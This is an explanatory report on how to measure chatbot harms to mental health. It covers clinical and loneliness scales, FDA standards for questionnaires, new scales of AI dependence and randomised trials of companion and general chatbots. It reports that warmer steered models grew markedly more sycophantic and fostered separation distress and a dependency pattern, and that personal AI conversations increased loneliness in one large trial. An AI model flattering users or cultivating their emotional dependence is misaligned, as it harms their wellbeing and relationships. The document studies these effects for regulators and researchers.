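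The Lubben Social Network Scale, designed for older adults, mostly counts social contacts. In the six-item form, people report how many relatives they see or hear from at least once a month, how many they can talk to about private matters and how many they could call on for help, then answer the same questions about friends. There is no diagnosis to check the scores against. Because the scale covers a user's actual contacts, it could show that someone who feels less lonely also sees fewer people.

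Companion chatbots can make scores on these scales misleading, because the scales were written before such products existed. The eight-item UCLA Loneliness Scale includes the statement "I can find companionship when I want it". A devoted Replika user can truthfully answer "often", which lowers her loneliness score. A respondent might also count the chatbot as a friend on the Lubben Social Network Scale. Unless the instructions say whether AI counts, a study could record growing dependence on a companion app as an improvement in social life.

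### Suicidal thoughts and behaviour

The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale is a structured interview, although self-report versions exist. It grades suicidal thoughts in five steps, which *Resilience and its association with hopelessness, depression, loneliness, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* lists as a wish to be dead, non-specific suicidal thoughts, thoughts of a method, intent, and intent with a plan. Other questions cover how often the thoughts occur, how well the person can control them, any attempts or preparations, and how dangerous any attempt was. The FDA recommends the scale for clinical trials, according to *High Serum Levels of IL-6 Are Associated with Suicide Attempt*.

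The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale is much better at identifying past suicide attempts than at predicting future ones. *A Review of Suicide Risk Assessment Tools and Their Measured Psychometric Properties* cites a sensitivity and specificity of 100% for classifying past attempts. For predicting attempts, the Korean version had a sensitivity of 58.6% and a specificity of 79.6%, so it missed about four in ten of the people who went on to attempt suicide. Lindh, Waern and colleagues (2018) point out in *Short term risk of non-fatal and fatal suicidal behaviours* that researchers had tested the scale's predictions mainly in young Americans.

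Suicide attempts are too rare to compare between two chatbots in a trial of ordinary size. Suicidal thoughts are more common, but researchers who ask about them must be ready to respond if a participant reports a suicide plan. Those who run anonymous online surveys often cannot, so some leave out the last question of the PHQ-9, which asks about thoughts of death or self-harm. Their studies then have no information on suicide risk, the harm that worries legislators most.

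### Teenagers and translations

Adult cut-offs do not transfer exactly to teenagers. In 2010, Richardson and colleagues compared the PHQ-9 with diagnostic interviews in 442 Americans aged 13 to 17 and found that a cut-off of 11 best balanced sensitivity (89.5%) and specificity (77.5%). These results are close enough to those for adults for the scale to be useful, but a single study of this size cannot establish the cut-off.

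Loneliness scales may need different items for different populations. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2018), in *Psychometric properties of the short-form UCLA Loneliness Scale (ULS-8) among Chinese adolescents*, gave the eight-item form to 3,480 pupils aged 10 to 19, and their results favoured a six-item version without the two positively worded statements. *The Mediating Role of Hopelessness* describes a Turkish version with seven items and a maximum score of 28 instead of 32, so a score of 20 means something different in Turkey than in the United States.

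Cut-offs also move between languages and countries:

| Scale and group | Best cut-off in the study | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9, Botswana | 9 | 72% | 76% |
| GAD-7, South Korea | 8 | 81% | 85% |
| GAD-7, Latvia | 5 | 80% | 70% |

The figures for Botswana come from *The validity and reliability of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening depression*, and those for South Korea from *The Psychometric Properties and Clinical Utility of the Korean Version of GAD-7*. At the usual cut-off of 10, the PHQ-9 identified only 69% of the depressed patients in the Botswana study. *Validity of the Spanish-Language Patient Health Questionnaires 2 and 9* pools studies in which the best cut-off for the PHQ-9 ranged from 5 to 12. Some of this variation is probably chance, but a regulator covering the 24 official EU languages could not assume that one cut-off suits them all.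 Comparing two versions of a chatbot within the same country avoids most of this problem.

### What a score can show about a product

A change in a questionnaire score does not show what caused it. People often turn to a chatbot when they feel bad, and many would feel better a month later anyway. Kounali and colleagues gave their patients no treatment, and even those who reported feeling the same had lower scores over time. A company that surveyed new users at the start and again after a month might well find an improvement its product did not cause. Distinguishing the product's effect from changes that would have happened anyway requires a comparison group, ideally one that is randomly assigned.

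Questionnaires can also miss harm because of when they are given. A PHQ-9 at the end of a month covers only the last two weeks, so it can miss a crisis in the first two. It can also come too early to detect the loss of friendships, which takes months. Kirk and colleagues found no difference in emotional health between users of warm and cold models after four weeks, which is good evidence about that period but not about longer use.

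These questionnaires were not designed to detect dependence or delusion. A man who believes his chatbot has revealed a cosmic secret may feel cheerful, energetic and absorbed in his daily life, and would therefore score well on the WHO-5. A woman who cannot get through an evening without her companion app may have few symptoms of depression as long as the app is working. Researchers have begun to develop separate scales for dependence on AI.

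### How the FDA accepts a questionnaire

Drug and device companies have long had to persuade regulators that a questionnaire measures what they say it does. The FDA explains what it looks for in two non-binding guidance documents, *Patient-Reported Outcome Measures* (2009) and *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025). The company must say what the questionnaire is supposed to measure, in whom and in what kind of study. The FDA then judges whether the evidence is strong enough for that use, not whether the questionnaire is valid in general. It calls a questionnaire that meets this standard "fit-for-purpose".

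Under this approach, a company that wanted to use the UCLA scale to show that a companion app does not make 13-year-olds lonelier would need more than the scale's reputation. It would have to interview 13-year-olds to check that they understand the statements as intended and that the statements cover what loneliness means to them. The FDA wants this evidence first because good statistical results cannot make up for a questionnaire with the wrong content. The company would also have to show that scores stay stable when nothing has changed, that different groups interpret the items the same way, and that the period the items cover suits the study. Children should answer for themselves where they can. Parents may report what they observe, such as a child staying in her room, but the FDA discourages them from answering for the child about how she feels.

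The FDA also expects companies to decide before the trial how large a change will count as meaningful, and to base that threshold on evidence such as patients' own ratings. For a trial of Rejoyn, a digital treatment for depression, *Supporting the Primary Outcomes of the Mirai Trial* (2026) estimated that a meaningful change on a 60-point depression scale was about 8 points based on clinicians' ratings of severity, and about 11 based on the PHQ-9. A company free to choose between such thresholds after the trial could pick whichever made its product look better. As a safeguard, the FDA suggests plotting the full range of changes in each group, which shows the share of people who changed by any given amount.

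The FDA rarely considers a trial adequate when participants know which treatment they are getting and the result depends on a questionnaire, because their expectations affect their answers. Researchers cannot hide from participants whether they have a chatbot, but they can hide which of two versions they have, as long as the differences are not obvious, and ask at the end which version participants think they had.

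A chatbot regulator could adopt most of this, but it would have to do so on its own initiative, because the FDA's work on AI and mental health concerns medical devices. Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025) describes the test case at the November 2025 advisory meeting, a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that the chair said the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools.

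The FDA notes that an unreliable or insensitive questionnaire tends to produce a finding of no effect. This hurts a drug company, which usually has to prove that its product has an effect, but it helps a chatbot company that wants to show its product has no harmful effect. A provider that gave the PHQ-9 to 200 healthy adults for two weeks and found no change, for example, would have learned very little. A regulator should accept such a result only if the study could have detected the harm in question.

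## Questionnaires for emotional dependence on AI

Psychologists now publish several new scales of dependence on AI a year, to measure what the clinical questionnaires leave out.

A scale for emotional dependence has to distinguish it from heavy use and attachment, as three invented users illustrate. Tom writes code with a chatbot for four hours a day but rarely thinks about it at weekends, so he is a heavy user. Ruth, a widow, chats with a companion app for half an hour every evening. She would be sad to lose it, but she still sees her friends, so she is attached rather than dependent. Leila has deleted and reinstalled the same app three times, and she now misses shifts because she talks to it through the night. Only Leila is emotionally dependent, so a good scale would give her a high score and the other two low ones.

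### How researchers build a scale

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed the usual steps to develop the 20-item Conversational AI Dependence Scale (CAIDS), as described in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*. They first asked 64 Chinese students to rate from 1 to 9 how dependent they felt on conversational AI. They then interviewed the 31 who scored above the average of 7.88 about their habits, motives and feelings.

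They then wrote the items, drawing on what they had heard and on seven existing questionnaires, most of them about excessive use of smartphones, social media, games, short videos or the internet. Six doctoral students in psychology helped revise them into 51 statements, which respondents rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree).

The third step was factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. If people who agree that they feel restless without the chatbot also tend to agree that they feel low without it, the two items probably reflect the same thing, called a factor. Chen and colleagues gave the 51 items to 547 students and removed those that fitted no factor well or fitted more than one. Twenty items in four dimensions remained:

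- Uncontrollability: frequent use that the person cannot limit, and a need for more of it.
- Withdrawal symptoms: unpleasant feelings when the chatbot is unavailable.
- Mood modification: use of the chatbot to feel better.
- Negative impact: conflict with relationships and other activities, and declining social and mental abilities.

None of the four is about intimacy, although the draft had five items about intimacy. The scale may therefore be a poor measure of the bonds that worry legislators.

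Factor analysis can only find patterns among the items researchers include. Many of the items came from questionnaires about technology addiction, so finding a withdrawal factor is unsurprising and does not show that dependence on AI is an addiction.

A structure found in one sample may be due to chance, so researchers test it in another. In a new sample of 687 students, the four dimensions fitted the answers reasonably well, scoring 0.92 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit. Internal consistency, or how closely answers to the items in a scale correlate with one another, ranged from 0.86 to 0.94, where the maximum is also 1.

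Internal consistency is calculated from a single sitting, so it does not show whether a person would get the same score next month. Chen and colleagues report no retest, so the correlation between scores from two sittings is unknown. This matters if a regulator wants to follow users over time. Scores in the second sample had an SD of 0.98 points. If the correlation were 0.8, about 95% of people who had not changed would get two scores within 1.2 points of each other. If it were 0.6, that margin would widen to 1.7 points, a third of the scale's range.

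The last step is to compare the scale with other measures. CAIDS scores correlated at 0.51 with a social media addiction scale and at 0.35 with loneliness. In another sample of 892 students, they correlated at 0.43 with depression and 0.74 with difficulties in friendships, but hardly at all with general wellbeing (−0.05).

The very high correlation with friendship difficulties is partly circular. The CAIDS has items on damage to relationships, and the friendship questionnaire has an item on losing touch with offline friends, so a student with this problem scores higher on both. Results for the separate dimensions support this, since negative impact correlated with depression at 0.54 but uncontrollability at only 0.25. The students also answered everything on one occasion, so when Chen and colleagues write that dependence "predicted" depression, they mean that the two were statistically associated,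 not that dependence came first.

The paper also concludes that dependence among Chinese students is relatively high, and higher among men than women. Without a cut-off, there is no standard for calling it high. One of the paper's headings mentions measurement invariance, but the paper gives no results for it, so men may have scored higher only because they were more willing to agree with the statements.

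### Shorter scales and borrowed ones

The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale (AICDS) has eight items and gives a single score. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* (Barrios, Torales et al., 2026) tested a Spanish version on 200 students in Paraguay. Students who screened positive for anxiety scored slightly higher, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for students' backgrounds and studies. Scores were not significantly linked to depression.

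Dependence thus correlates with depression on the CAIDS but not on the AICDS. This may be because the Paraguayan sample was small and answered only two questions about depression. It may also be because the CAIDS counts harm as part of dependence. Items about harm to a person's life will correlate with depression more strongly than items about trust and frequent consultation, regardless of how chatbots affect people.

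Researchers disagree about what the eight items of the AICDS measure. Barrios and colleagues describe excessive trust, compulsive consultation and difficulty functioning without the chatbot. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link Between Social Anxiety and Psychological* treats the scores as a degree of reliance, not as evidence of addiction or problematic use. Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025) write in *LLM-D12* that the scale mainly captures observable patterns of use and leaves out the emotional side.

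Other teams have adapted questionnaires about human relationships. In *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the five items on craving from a scale of emotional dependence on other people and replaced the person with AI. Five experts reviewed the wording, and teenagers checked that they understood it. Then 1,589 Chinese pupils with an average age of 14.6 completed the items.

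| | CAIDS | AICDS, Spanish version | Affective dependence on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Chen and colleagues | Barrios and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
| Items | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| Dimensions | Uncontrollability, withdrawal, mood modification, negative impact | One | One (craving) |
| Sample | 547 and 687 Chinese students | 200 students in Paraguay | 1,589 Chinese pupils |
| Internal consistency | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
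| Retest | None reported | None; single survey | None; single survey |
| Cut-off | None | None | None |
| Evidence that scores predict later harm | None; correlates with distress at the same time | None; no link with anxiety after adjustment | None; correlates weakly (0.17) with anxiety at the same time |

Yang and colleagues' five-item scale has an internal consistency of 0.95. This implies that the items correlate with one another at nearly 0.8 on average, so they may be almost the same question repeated. The scale correlated at only 0.22 with addiction to short videos, which shows that it measures something other than a general tendency to overuse screens. Yang and colleagues have not yet compared it with how often the pupils use AI, so it could still partly reflect heavy use.

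*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (Liu, Shih and colleagues, 2026) studied 666 adults in China, most of whom used companion apps for romance, role play or emotional support. Its dependence scale has six items. Three cover difficulty cutting down, distress without access and continued use despite harm. The other three cover feeling understood by the AI, relying on it for emotional stability and preferring it to talking with people. A user could score high on the second set and low on the first, but the total would not show the difference. The researchers previously called the same six items "pathological emotional dependency". They now call them "problematic emotional dependence" and state that the scale has no clinical threshold and cannot diagnose anyone.

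Many scales come from research on problematic internet use, a broad term for online behaviour that people cannot control or that harms them. A typical item, from a scale first written for smartphones, is "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence" (*AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students*). *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects of AI*, one of the few studies with a follow-up, uses similar items, but its outcome was engagement at work, which is not among the harms that concern lawmakers.

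Other scales separate practical from emotional dependence. The LLM-D12, which Yankouskaya and colleagues tested on 526 British adults, has six items on instrumental dependency (relying on a language model for decisions and mental work) and six on relationship dependency. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues, 2026) found the same two parts in a test on 387 users and kept 11 of the 12 items. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) also found both parts.

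This separation clearly helps regulators, because Tom's coding no longer counts towards his emotional score. But Yankouskaya and colleagues define relationship dependency as the tendency to see a language model as socially meaningful, sentient or companion-like. That definition could include someone who believes a chatbot is conscious but talks to it once a week and has no trouble stopping.

The Large Language Model Dependence Scale makes a similar division, into functional and existential dependence. In their review of the field, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) find that the functional part mostly reflects trust in the model's output. The existential part contains the symptoms of addiction: withdrawal, tolerance (needing more to get the same effect) and impaired functioning. The names can be confusing because addiction researchers use "functional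 dependence" for dependence that impairs functioning. Yankouskaya and colleagues instead describe the existential part as a deep attachment involving identity, emotional regulation and companionship.

*Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents a 22-item scale with four parts: emotional, functional and cognitive dependence, and loss of control. An official could look at the emotional and loss-of-control scores together and ignore the rest. But *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* quotes a sample item for emotional dependence, "I feel uneasy or insecure without the help of AI", that a student who is nervous about an essay might agree with without having any bond with the chatbot.

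### One word, several meanings

Dagnino and colleagues searched two large databases in July 2025 and found 37 studies of problematic AI use that met their criteria. Most were cross-sectional, meaning they questioned each person only once. Twenty studied university students and 17 took place in China, so the findings may reflect academic pressure more than the experiences of lonely people who use companion apps.

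The studies use "dependence", "addiction", "overreliance" and "compulsive use" inconsistently. Some treat dependence and addiction as synonyms, while others reserve addiction for the more severe condition. Eight give no explicit definition.

The reviewers compared each study's definition with the items it used. Six studies set out to examine psychological or emotional dependence, but only one measured it with items about an emotional bond. Four used items on addiction or compulsive use, and one used a mixture. Another study defined dependence as a behaviour but combined difficulty stopping with statements such as "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and a preference for ChatGPT when looking up information. Three users could each agree with a different one of these items. One study of friendship apps took seven items from a fast-food addiction scale.

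This mismatch limits the conclusions that the literature as a whole can support. The review finds that dependence tends to go with loneliness, social anxiety and depression, but the studies showing this often measured different things under the same name. A company asked to report its users' "AI dependence" could choose whichever published scale gave the lowest figure and cite a journal article to justify it.

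*Always Want to Use it for Everything* tested whether existing dependence scales match what people mean when they call themselves dependent on AI, which comparing the scales with one another cannot show. It surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. The 74 who agreed that they were dependent on AI still disagreed, on average, with the items from existing scales. When asked whether they were *emotionally* dependent on chatbots, both those who considered themselves dependent on AI and those who did not typically chose the lowest possible answer, "strongly disagree".

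These young adults said they turned to the chatbot first for almost everything, used it to save time, and relied on it to learn, make decisions and sometimes calm themselves down. Many felt that their abilities were fading as a result. One said they needed to consult a chatbot before making any decision. This group used chatbots more often than the others did, typically several times a day, but their sessions did not clearly differ in length.

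The scales may miss real dependence, or the participants may have been describing something else, since only five of the 74 used chatbots for purposes related to companionship. The second explanation seems more likely for emotional dependence, and a study of Replika users might give a very different result. Even in this group, answers to several items correlated at 0.4 to 0.5 with how dependent people said they were, so the scales put people in roughly the right order. But a cut-off set at the point where people begin to agree with the items would have missed most of those who considered themselves dependent.

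### The dispute over addiction

Most of these scales are based on a six-component model of addiction that the psychologist Mark Griffiths set out in 2005. An addictive activity dominates a person's thoughts (salience), changes their mood, needs to increase to have the same effect (tolerance), causes distress when they stop (withdrawal), conflicts with the rest of their life, and draws them back after they try to quit (relapse).

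Some users describe their experience in just these terms. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries by people who reported addictive use of chatbots. Of these, 197 mentioned symptoms:

| Symptom | Entries | Share of the 197 |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | 109 | 55% |
| Conflict with other activities | 63 | 32% |
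| Relapse | 45 | 23% |
| Withdrawal | 38 | 19% |
| Mood modification | 28 | 14% |

One user reported repeatedly deleting and reinstalling the app, and feeling chest pain when doing anything else. Accounts like this suggest more than enthusiasm for a new tool, because people describe failed attempts to stop and continued use despite harm they recognise, which are the most important features of established addictions.

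The study cannot show how common such cases are, because the researchers searched for posts about addiction and kept only those whose writers said they had the problem. They also looked for Griffiths's six components when they coded the symptoms, though one of the six, tolerance, is not among the nine symptoms they list. Most cases were not about a relationship. The largest group, with 125 entries, described absorption in role play and stories, while 86 entries described attachment to a chatbot as a companion. A scale limited to emotional bonds could miss many people who have lost control of their use.

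Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, argue that the concept of "ChatGPT addiction" is premature. They accept that a behaviour can be addictive, but only with convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and impaired functioning, which they find is missing from chatbot research. Researchers had by then based at least four scales on criteria for substance use disorders. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues warn that researchers may turn an everyday habit into an illness, leading to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation.

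Their objection is strongest against items whose meaning changes when they are applied to conversations instead of drugs. Thinking about heroin all day is a sign of a serious problem, but someone who thinks about a chatbot all day may be writing a novel with it. Distress at separation is just as ambiguous, because people also miss their friends. Research on social media supports the concern. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) questions the common practice of adding such items into one total and using it to classify young people as pathological users. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that salience and tolerance are peripheral to problematic social media use, but they built their uncontrollability dimension largely from these two.

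Whether someone is classed as having a gaming problem depends on which symptoms the official criteria include. As Shen and colleagues summarise the criteria, the American psychiatric manual, DSM-5, lists nine for internet gaming disorder and requires five for a diagnosis. A questionnaire that only counted them could flag a person for preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance, escapism and hiding the habit, even if that person had not lost control or suffered damage to daily life. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 names three core features: impaired control, growing priority over other activities and continuation despite negative consequences. Leila has all three, while Tom and Ruth have none. The critics' objection would apply much less to a chatbot scale built on the ICD-11 features.

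Dagnino and colleagues argue that the addiction model can also miss harm. Unlike a slot machine, a chatbot can simulate understanding and agree with everything a user says. A teenager might gradually come to prefer it to other people without craving it or ever trying to stop. Questionnaire items on tolerance and withdrawal would not detect this, even though it is close to what the KIDS Act is meant to prevent. The act refers to emotional dependencies, not addiction, so a regulator could respond to evidence of harmful reliance without deciding whether it is a disease.

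To help separate dependence from attachment and habit, researchers could recruit high scorers who want to cut down, agree on a daily limit with each of them, and check the app's logs for a month. If most kept to the limit with little trouble, the scale would be measuring attachment or habit. If most repeatedly exceeded it while still wanting to cut down, "loss of control" would be a fair description.

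Evidence of harm should come from outside the questionnaire, for example from sleep trackers, attendance records or friends. The most useful comparison would be between people who use a chatbot for the same number of hours but have different dependence scores. If the high scorers sleep and work as well as the low scorers, the score adds nothing to hours of use as a measure of harm.

Repeated measurement would show whether emotional dependence lasts. Clinicians normally diagnose gaming disorder only after symptoms have lasted 12 months, and an infatuation with a new companion app may fade in six weeks. A claim that dependence causes harm would also need evidence that high scores come before the harm and predict it among people who were equally depressed and lonely at the start.

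Dagnino and colleagues recommend that new scales measure how much people use AI separately from whether that use distresses them or impairs their lives. If the scales also measured attachment, Tom would score high only on use and Ruth only on attachment, and Leila would stand out on impairment.

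## Randomised trials of chatbot use

Randomised trials can test what chatbot use causes, including dependence, which a high dependence score alone cannot show. Several teams have now run trials lasting one to five weeks. Chatbots made people lonelier in one trial, less lonely in another, and had no detectable effect in most of the rest. Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences in what the teams compared the chatbot with and when they asked people how they felt.

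### Five strengths of warmth

Kirk and colleagues wanted versions of one chatbot that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user, through humour, simulated feelings, claims of lived experience and interest in the user's life. Users can override an instruction to be friendly by asking the model to "act more like a tool", so the researchers did not use this simpler method. When they simulated such requests, models that relied on instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale.

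They therefore used a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal activity as it processes text. Adding the full vector to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, made it warm and chatty, and subtracting it made it cold and formal. They used five strengths: −1, −0.5, 0 (the unaltered model), +0.5 and +1. Even at strengths slightly beyond this range, the simulated requests moved the steered model by less than a quarter of a point.

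Raising the vector's strength from −1.5 to +1.5 also increased the model's score on sycophancy tests from 37% to 89%. The warm versions in the trial were therefore probably more agreeable too, and the results can't show which of the two qualities affected people.

Each participant was also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or British policy, and to use a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Of the 2,028 adults who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 completed the trial. Dropout did not differ between the versions, so the groups remained comparable.

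The 6.04-point difference in sadness at parting between the warm and cold versions comes from a statement that participants rated each Friday: "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress. Participants' ratings of feeling understood by the AI were 10.3 points higher with the warm versions. Over the month, separation distress rose while the feeling of being understood declined. Participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more after the twentieth. A company that tested a warm chatbot in a single session would have overestimated how much users would enjoy it and missed their growing sadness at parting.

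Attachment peaked with the moderately warm version, at a strength of +0.5, which also produced the strongest wish for future AI companionship. A regulator who tested only the two extremes would have missed the version with the strongest effect, and a company that toned its chatbot down from +1 to +0.5 would have made users more attached. The researchers also had an automated judge score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model was equivalent to about +0.28, so typical products were already approaching the peak.

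Memory had few effects, which is relevant to the KIDS Act's default ban on reusing a minor's earlier conversations. Participants clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered them, and memory made it seem slightly more like a friend, but memory did not affect their emotional or social health. Even without memory, participants felt that the warm versions remembered them better than the cold ones did. Children and people who have used the same companion for a year might react differently, but this result gives little reason to expect that removing memory alone would prevent dependence.

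Emotional health differed by 0.00 SD between users of the warm and cold chatbots (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). This is strong evidence against a large average effect of warmth over four weeks, but not against serious harm to a few users. Because both groups talked to a chatbot, any harm that the warm and cold versions cause equally would not appear in this difference.

To see what repeated use adds, the researchers ran a separate study in which 1,506 other adults had one session and answered a survey about a month later. A single session with a warm version had no effect on emotional health or the wish for companionship a month later. People who had discussed politics for a month had better emotional health than this single-session group, while those who had discussed personal matters had about the same. The small disadvantage of personal conversations may therefore reflect a lack of improvement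 rather than harm. This comparison between the two studies is weaker than the others because it was not randomised.

### The goodbye test

Questionnaires depend on what people are willing to admit, so Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money.

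In the month-long study, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye. Their separation distress averaged 66 points, compared with 36 among those who left at once, so the choice seems to reflect attachment. It also reflects politeness, since roughly 28% of people said goodbye after a single session. That figure is inferred from the odds of saying goodbye, which were about twice as high after a month as after one session.

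The test did not clearly separate warm versions from cold ones. Goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm version, but many people also said goodbye to the coldest, and the average difference between warm and cold versions was not statistically significant. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. A regulator who relied on the goodbye rate alone might class a brusque chatbot as one that fosters attachment.

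The goodbye test is still worth developing, since it takes a few minutes and needs no questionnaire. It would need a comparison group that had used the product only once, to show how many people say goodbye out of politeness.

### One extra person in 23

In the trial, for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed a pattern of dependency. Epidemiologists call this figure the number needed to harm.

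To calculate it, Kirk and colleagues estimated each participant's trend in "liking", based on daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was, and in "wanting", based on weekly ratings of sadness at parting. They then sorted participants by whether each trend went up or down.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanting rose** | 45.2% | 23.0% (the dependency pattern) |
| **Wanting fell** | 13.8% | 18.1% |

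The idea that people may want something more and more while enjoying it less comes from research on drug addiction. The figures imply that about 25% of people who used warm versions of the chatbot showed this pattern, compared with 21% of those who used cold ones. The number needed to harm is 1 divided by the difference in risk, which is roughly 4.3 percentage points here, giving 23. It was 11 when people who had personal conversations with a warm version were compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one.

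The definition uses only the direction of each trend, so small changes count as much as large ones. Ruth, the widow who is attached to her companion app but not dependent on it, would count as dependent if her sadness at parting rose by 2 points and her enthusiasm fell by 1. Leila, who has lost control of her use, would not count if she liked her app more each week.

The statistical method also pulls each person's trend towards the group average. Average sadness was rising, so someone whose answers barely changed would usually count as wanting the AI more. Most of that rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of it may be a reaction to the study ending.

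The estimate is also uncertain because of chance. A test that looked only for an increase gave a p-value of 0.025, which implies a 95% interval for the difference from about zero to 9 percentage points. The true number needed to harm could be as low as 12, or so high that warmth has practically no effect on the pattern.

Because participants were randomised, the result is reasonable evidence that warmth made this combination of trends more common. Nobody checked whether the people with the pattern had lost control of their use or were neglecting other parts of life, so the result is not evidence that one user in 23 becomes dependent in the sense lawmakers intend. A different rule for defining the pattern, such as a rise of at least 10 points in sadness, would give a different number, so a regulator using this measure would have to set the rule before the trial.

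### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of communicating (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or free choice). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

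The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that people who used voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, after adjusting for time spent. This adjustment is a problem because the assigned condition affected time spent: people with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, while people who typed averaged 4.4. Adjusting for time therefore compares an ordinary voice user who spends six minutes a day with an unusually keen text user who does the same. If keen users are also more dependent, voice will look protective even if it has no effect.

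The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. This is the trial's randomised result, so a regulator should give it the most weight. However, there was little dependence to detect, with an average score of 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, but they chose how much time to spend and the researchers did not assign it. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which helps, but not for what happened during the month. Someone whose partner leaves in the second week, for example, may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more. OpenAI itself describes these links as correlations that do not establish causes. A trial that randomly assigned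 some people five minutes a day and others thirty would be a much better test of whether heavier use causes these outcomes.

Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether using it is better or worse than not using it. On average, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

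### Chatbots compared with other activities

Other trials have compared chatbot use with another activity. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent in screenshots as proof. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health.

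People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends. The paper's abstract suggests this may be "cause for concern", but these people mostly reported more positive effects, and their scores on a separate scale of social health did not change accordingly. Participants were also not randomly assigned to see Replika as humanlike.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) found that word games (Wordle and its sister games) were more habit-forming than Replika four weeks after the trial. This is some evidence that companion apps are not habit-forming for most people who try them. But the games offer a new puzzle every day, so they are a demanding comparison, and people paid to try a companion may be less susceptible than those who seek one out.

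Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues had 296 first-semester students spend two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with an AI designed to be an ideal friend, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal.

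The largest trial has the most worrying results. *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) asked half of its participants in France to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The chatbot group became lonelier, more depressed in mood and less satisfied with life, and ate dinner alone more often. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the chatbot group also spent less time in person with friends and family. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations may prolong brooding and leave people less inclined to go out or call somebody.

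This trial is the best evidence so far that personal conversations with AI can cause harm, because the comparison group did not have to use a chatbot and the effects extend to behaviour such as eating alone. It does not fully isolate the chatbot's effect, because participants in the first group had to think about their personal lives every day, which might lower some people's mood even if they wrote in a diary instead. A third group that kept a diary, as in the student trial, would test this. Participants also knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers.

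A smaller five-week study, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025), found a large increase in attachment to AI. The researchers asked one group to use ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Pi for social and emotional purposes for ten minutes a day, while the other group used technology as usual. They balanced the groups for gender, earlier use of AI and mental health conditions. Among the 149 people who finished, perceived attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points in the chatbot group. The researchers call the study exploratory.

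That figure is hard to interpret. Some participants may have become attached because one of the suggested activities was to try to build a friendship or deep emotional relationship with the AI. The groups also answered slightly different questions, with active users rating the product they had been given and the others rating AI in general. About a quarter of participants dropped out, and those who disliked talking to a chatbot about their feelings may have been more likely to leave.

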